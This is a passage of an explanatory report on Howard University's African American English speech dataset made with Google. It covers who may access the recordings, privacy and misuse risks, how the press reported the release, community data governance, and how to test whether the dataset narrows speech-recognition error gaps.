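Short answers can still add up to many examples of AAE grammar. The snippets that Koenecke and colleagues took from CORAAL averaged about 17 seconds, and those they checked for dialect contained about 0.5 grammatical features each. At that rate, 600 hours would contain roughly 65,000 examples. The true number could be much lower if participants code-switched or the questions gave them few chances to use AAE grammar.

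A developer could train a system on Howard's recordings and test it on CORAAL to see whether any improvement carries over to different speakers and to conversation.

### Plans to widen the coverage

The team is trying to set up a Consortium for African American English Dialect to collect more recordings, including from states with small Black populations such as Arizona. This would widen the dataset's geographic coverage, but adding speakers from states already covered might be just as useful if some of those states have only a few speakers in the dataset.

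Williams also hopes to add other dialects of the African diaspora spoken in the United States. Green has said his work on the project already includes features of Caribbean American speech, so the present recordings may contain some. Labels for speakers' backgrounds would be especially important in a larger collection, because a system could improve for one group while still making many errors with another.

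## Who owns the dataset, who may use it and how its release was reported

Howard University owns the Project EBV recordings, so it can decide who besides Google may use them. It has opened them to researchers at other HBCUs first and may admit other organisations later. These limits help protect the speakers but make it hard for outsiders to check whether the recordings improve speech recognition.

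### Who has access

Statements from Howard and reports from 2025 give the following picture:

| Group | Access to the recordings |
|---|---|
| Howard | Owns and stores them, and grants licences |
| Google | May use them to improve its products |
| Researchers at HBCUs | May apply to use them for specific projects |
| Other companies and universities | None yet; Howard will consider them later |

Washingtonian reported that each application must be for a specific project. This lets Howard judge the purpose as well as the applicant. Measuring error rates, for example, poses less risk to the speakers than generating voices like theirs. WTOP's *Speech recognition programs don’t get everything right, especially if you’re Black* (2025) gave chatbots and model evaluation as examples of the academic work HBCUs could do with the data.

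Howard has discussed access with other large companies, so Google's licence does not seem to be exclusive. This matters to Black people who use other companies' products. Apple's system had the widest racial gap in the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, and Apple can train on Howard's recordings only if Howard grants it a licence.

### Rules on use

Gloria Washington told NPR in October 2023 that the team had written guidelines at the start and that Google had agreed to follow them. Under these first rules, Google may not try to find the people who supplied recordings. She said more vaguely that other companies may not "further marginalize" the speakers. That would probably rule out tracing them too, but she did not say so.

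Such a rule is needed because removing names does not make a voice anonymous. Speaker-recognition software turns a voice into numbers and compares them with numbers from other recordings. A company that holds voice recordings linked to customer accounts could in principle match an unnamed speaker to a customer. What people say can also identify them. The researchers behind CORAAL removed personal information such as addresses, according to *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, but the voices remain recognisable.

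Another possible misuse, besides tracing, is screening job applicants or callers by dialect. Google's researchers have already built a classifier that picks out AAE from recordings, and someone could use a similar tool for this. In Howard Magazine, Flannery cites a 2024 study in Nature which found that language models associate AAE speakers with strongly negative stereotypes. A system that recognises the dialect accurately could therefore still treat its speakers unfairly.

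Lucretia Williams spoke at a Howard symposium about creating and enforcing "Dataset Fair Use Guidelines", according to The Dig. Howard does not appear to have published the guidelines, so it is unclear whether they are the rules Washington described in 2023, whether they forbid dialect screening, and who decides if a user has broken them.

The origin of the rules is also slightly unclear. Washington presented them as conditions that Google accepted, while Heldreth wrote in Google's announcement that the company's AI Principles "directly inspired" Howard's best practices. Both accounts can be true, but if Howard based its rules on promises Google had already made, they may restrict Google less than Washington's description suggests.

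Howard could presumably enforce its terms by refusing to renew a licence or demanding that a company delete its copies. Deleting the files would prevent further training on them but would not undo their effect on models already trained.

### When Howard released the dataset

The first published release date was wrong or at least premature. The Dig reported on Williams's talk at a symposium on April 15 and added that the dataset "will be made publicly available this month". The article has no date, but the symposium almost certainly took place in 2025, because the dataset was still unreleased and Howard Magazine's Fall 2025 issue quotes a presentation in which Williams made nearly the same remark about code-switching.

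Howard issued its press release about two months later, and a copy on the news site myMotherLode is dated 24 June 2025. The plan for a public release had changed by then, and Howard said the Howard African American English Dataset 1.0 would "initially be made available exclusively" to researchers and institutions within HBCUs. It would consider others later, favouring those whose work matched its values of inclusivity, empowerment and community-driven research.

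Howard may have changed its plans between April and June, or The Dig may have used "publicly available" loosely for any release outside the project team. Howard has not explained the difference. The word "exclusively" also needs qualifying, since the same press release confirms that Google can use the data.

Williams told WTOP that HBCUs should have the dataset first, for any research they wanted to do, and that the next step would be to work out how to give it to companies. Neither she nor Howard set a date for this.

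### How news outlets reported the release

Howard's press release opened by announcing that Howard and Google had "released data today which can be used by artificial intelligence developers", and mentioned only near the end that use was limited to HBCUs. A reader who stopped early would reasonably have thought that any developer could get the recordings.

Some outlets reported the terms accurately. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition for African Americans* said that only HBCU researchers would have access to the collection at first, and that Google would also use it. AURN News' *Can This Howard and Google Project Make AI Less Biased?* quoted the project's website on the HBCU restriction and the possibility of broader access.

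Two other reports did not mention that developers other than Google had no access to the data. Black Enterprise's *Howard University Teams Up With Google To Help AI Better Understand Black Voices* covered Howard's ownership, its control of licensing and Google's right to use the data, but omitted this restriction. *Howard And Google Release New Dataset To Help AI Understand African American English* (Katsha, 2025), written for the website People of Color in Tech, also omitted it.

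Katsha also wrote that researchers "spent 600 hours collecting data", but 600 hours is the length of the audio, as Katsha wrote in the article's opening sentence. The team spent more than a year recruiting and recording speakers.

The Hub News reported that HBCUs had priority but misstated the reason, saying it was because their work matched Howard's values. Howard had set matching its values as a condition for organisations outside the HBCU network, as a way to choose among them later.

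The San Antonio Observer overstated the project's results in the subheading of *HBCU-Led Project Aims to Fix AI Bias Against Black Speech*, which read "AI Is Finally Learning to Understand Black Voices". Howard had announced a collection of recordings that could help with this, but had not reported that any system had improved.

### Use and plans since the release

Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence states that HBCU teams have first access to the dataset. But in August 2025, The Hilltop reported that only Google was using it. Both statements can be true, because first access means permission to apply, and HBCU researchers may still have been applying or preparing their projects two months after the release.

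"Only Google" probably meant that Google was the only outside company. In the same article, Washington said the dataset was already being used to study deepfakes, artificial recordings or videos that imitate real people. The aim was to protect people by distinguishing real voices from fake ones.

Recordings of real AAE could help detect deepfakes. Developers usually train deepfake detectors on both genuine and artificial speech, and a detector trained on little genuine AAE might mistake a real Black speaker for a fake. The same recordings could help someone create convincing imitations, which is another reason for Howard to control access. The Hilltop did not name the researchers or report any results.

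Washington also told The Hilltop that Howard was discussing guidelines for the data with large companies. The university was exploring licences as a way to raise money and add safeguards. These aims can conflict, since each new licence brings in income but also gives more people access to the recordings. Washington said that any company given access must want "to also protect the community".

Washington wants the planned consortium of HBCUs to protect the data. If its members shared decisions about access, Howard would no longer decide alone on requests from companies that might also fund its research.

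As of December 2026, Howard does not appear to have announced a licence for another company, opened the dataset beyond HBCUs or launched the consortium. In October, Hill (2026) still described improving speech recognition as work in progress in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*.

### Commercial benefit and community control

One objection to the arrangement is that Google gains commercially from the speech of people it had served badly. Darryl Wright, a Google product manager, told The Root that he was excited to "take Black language" and put it in technology for all of Google's users. He also praised Howard's access to the Black community. A critic could read these remarks as evidence that Google used a trusted university to get something it could not easily get by itself.

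The project's defenders can reasonably reply that Google paid for the work, that participants chose to take part and were paid, and that Black users should benefit if the products improve. David Green told Flannery that people often don't know that AI developers train on their public writing. Project EBV participants at least knew they were recording speech for a technology project.

Participants received a one-off payment, but Google can keep using what its systems learn from the dataset. Howard may also earn money from future licences, and it has not announced whether participants or their communities would receive a share.

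Howard's ownership of the dataset is unusual in research on AAE and speech recognition. In a 2025 review, Cunningham and colleagues found community governance underdeveloped in this field and presented Project EBV as a model of data sovereignty, meaning that a community controls data about itself. They compare it with Māori-led language technology in New Zealand. Of the 44 papers they reviewed, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, and none of those 31 involved a community-led audit or let the community define fairness.

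Their praise is limited as evidence. They cite only Google's 2023 announcement, so they were judging a plan, not how Howard has handled requests since. They also say that HBCUs control the recordings, although Howard alone owns them and other HBCUs must apply for access. A Google research award helped fund the review.

In their review, Cunningham and colleagues propose a higher standard than university ownership. They want bodies such as community advisory boards or data trusts to have real authority over updating, retraining and withdrawing a system, and they warn that developers too often treat community feedback only as consultation. Project EBV's events and newsletter gave people information and a chance to ask questions, but neither Howard nor Google has described a body through which participants could refuse a licence.

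Students have asked what they will gain. Chase Howard, the first-year student who called for internships, told The Hilltop that students themselves must pressure the organisations involved. He thinks young people from HBCUs and the communities concerned should be "in the room on these projects". Access to the data could give students useful research experience, but would not by itself give them influence at Google.

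### Restricted access and outside checks

Restricting access to the recordings protects speakers but weakens outside scrutiny. Researchers at other universities cannot check for transcription errors, count the speakers from each state or test a company's claim that its system has improved. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies still conduct most of their bias audits internally, without outside validation. If Google alone trains on the data and measures the result, Project EBV will also lack outside validation.

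*WAXAL* (2026), a speech dataset covering 27 African languages, is more open. African universities and community organisations helped collect it, and it is available under Google's name on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. It includes 2,340 hours of transcribed speech in 19 languages, recorded by asking people to describe pictures. Outside researchers can repeat the published tests or look for weaknesses, but nobody can easily recall the recordings if someone misuses them.

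Howard could allow more scrutiny without publishing any audio. It could release the number of speakers by age, gender and region, in groups large enough to prevent anyone from being identified. It could also set aside some recordings for testing, run companies' systems on them and publish the scores so that researchers could compare the systems fairly.

### Results so far

Neither Howard nor Google appears to have published error rates from training or testing a system on the Howard African American English Dataset 1.0. The closest result comes from a Howard student project that may use some of the same recordings.

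In *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026) report transcribing more than 200 hours of AAE speech in a question-and-response style. They divided it into training, validation and test sets and evaluated systems including OpenAI's Whisper, Amazon Transcribe and Deepgram. Several commercial systems had a higher word error rate on this speech than on general benchmarks. Error rates fell as the team fine-tuned models on the recordings, but this work was unfinished and the abstract gives no figures.

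The format and the researchers suggest a connection with Project EBV. Saurav Aryal and Washington co-wrote the project's case study, and the project's participants also answered questions. But Akomoize and colleagues do not name the project. Howard University's lab page *Improving speech recognition technology for AAVE (African American Vernacular English) speakers*, which seems to describe the same work, says only that the lab collected more than 200 hours of audio and that the research began in 2024. The recordings could be part of Project EBV's 600 hours or a separate collection.

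The comparison with general benchmarks is also weak evidence of a dialect gap. Benchmark recordings may have clearer sound or contain prepared sentences, and either could lower the error rate. To isolate the effect of dialect, the team would need recordings of other speakers made in the same way.

### A test of whether the dataset helps

A convincing test would compare the same system before and after training on Howard's recordings, using speakers who were not in its training data. *WAXAL* kept its test speakers out of training. Fine-tuning on its data reduced the average word error rate by up to 58% for Whisper-Large-v3 and up to 17% for MMS-1B-all, so the choice of model can greatly affect how useful a dataset appears.

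Howard could set aside a fifth of its speakers for testing, or about 106 people with 120 hours of speech. That averages only three people per state, so results for individual states would be unreliable, but researchers could group states into larger dialect regions. They should report each region separately, since good results in a region with many speakers could hide poor ones elsewhere. They could also leave one region out of training to see whether the improvement extends to an unfamiliar variety of AAE.

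The dataset contains only AAE, so the test should also include white speakers from the same regions, answering similar questions on their own phones. Researchers could then match the groups by age, gender and length of answer. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* used a related technique, propensity score matching, which pairs recordings that are similar in characteristics other than the one under study.

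The following invented figures show why the comparison matters:

| | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| After training, first outcome | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| After training, second outcome | 14% | 5% | 9 points |

In both outcomes, errors for Black speakers fall by 30%. In the first, most of the gap between Black and white speakers disappears. In the second, errors for white speakers fall by an even larger percentage, so the error rate for Black speakers goes from twice that of white speakers to almost three times. A company that published only the results for Black speakers could not show which outcome had occurred.

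Researchers should also train a second copy of the system on the same number of hours of other American speech, recorded in the same format, because any additional phone recordings might help a system cope with background noise and short answers. If the copy trained on AAE did better with Black speakers than the second copy, that would be good evidence that the dialect itself had helped.
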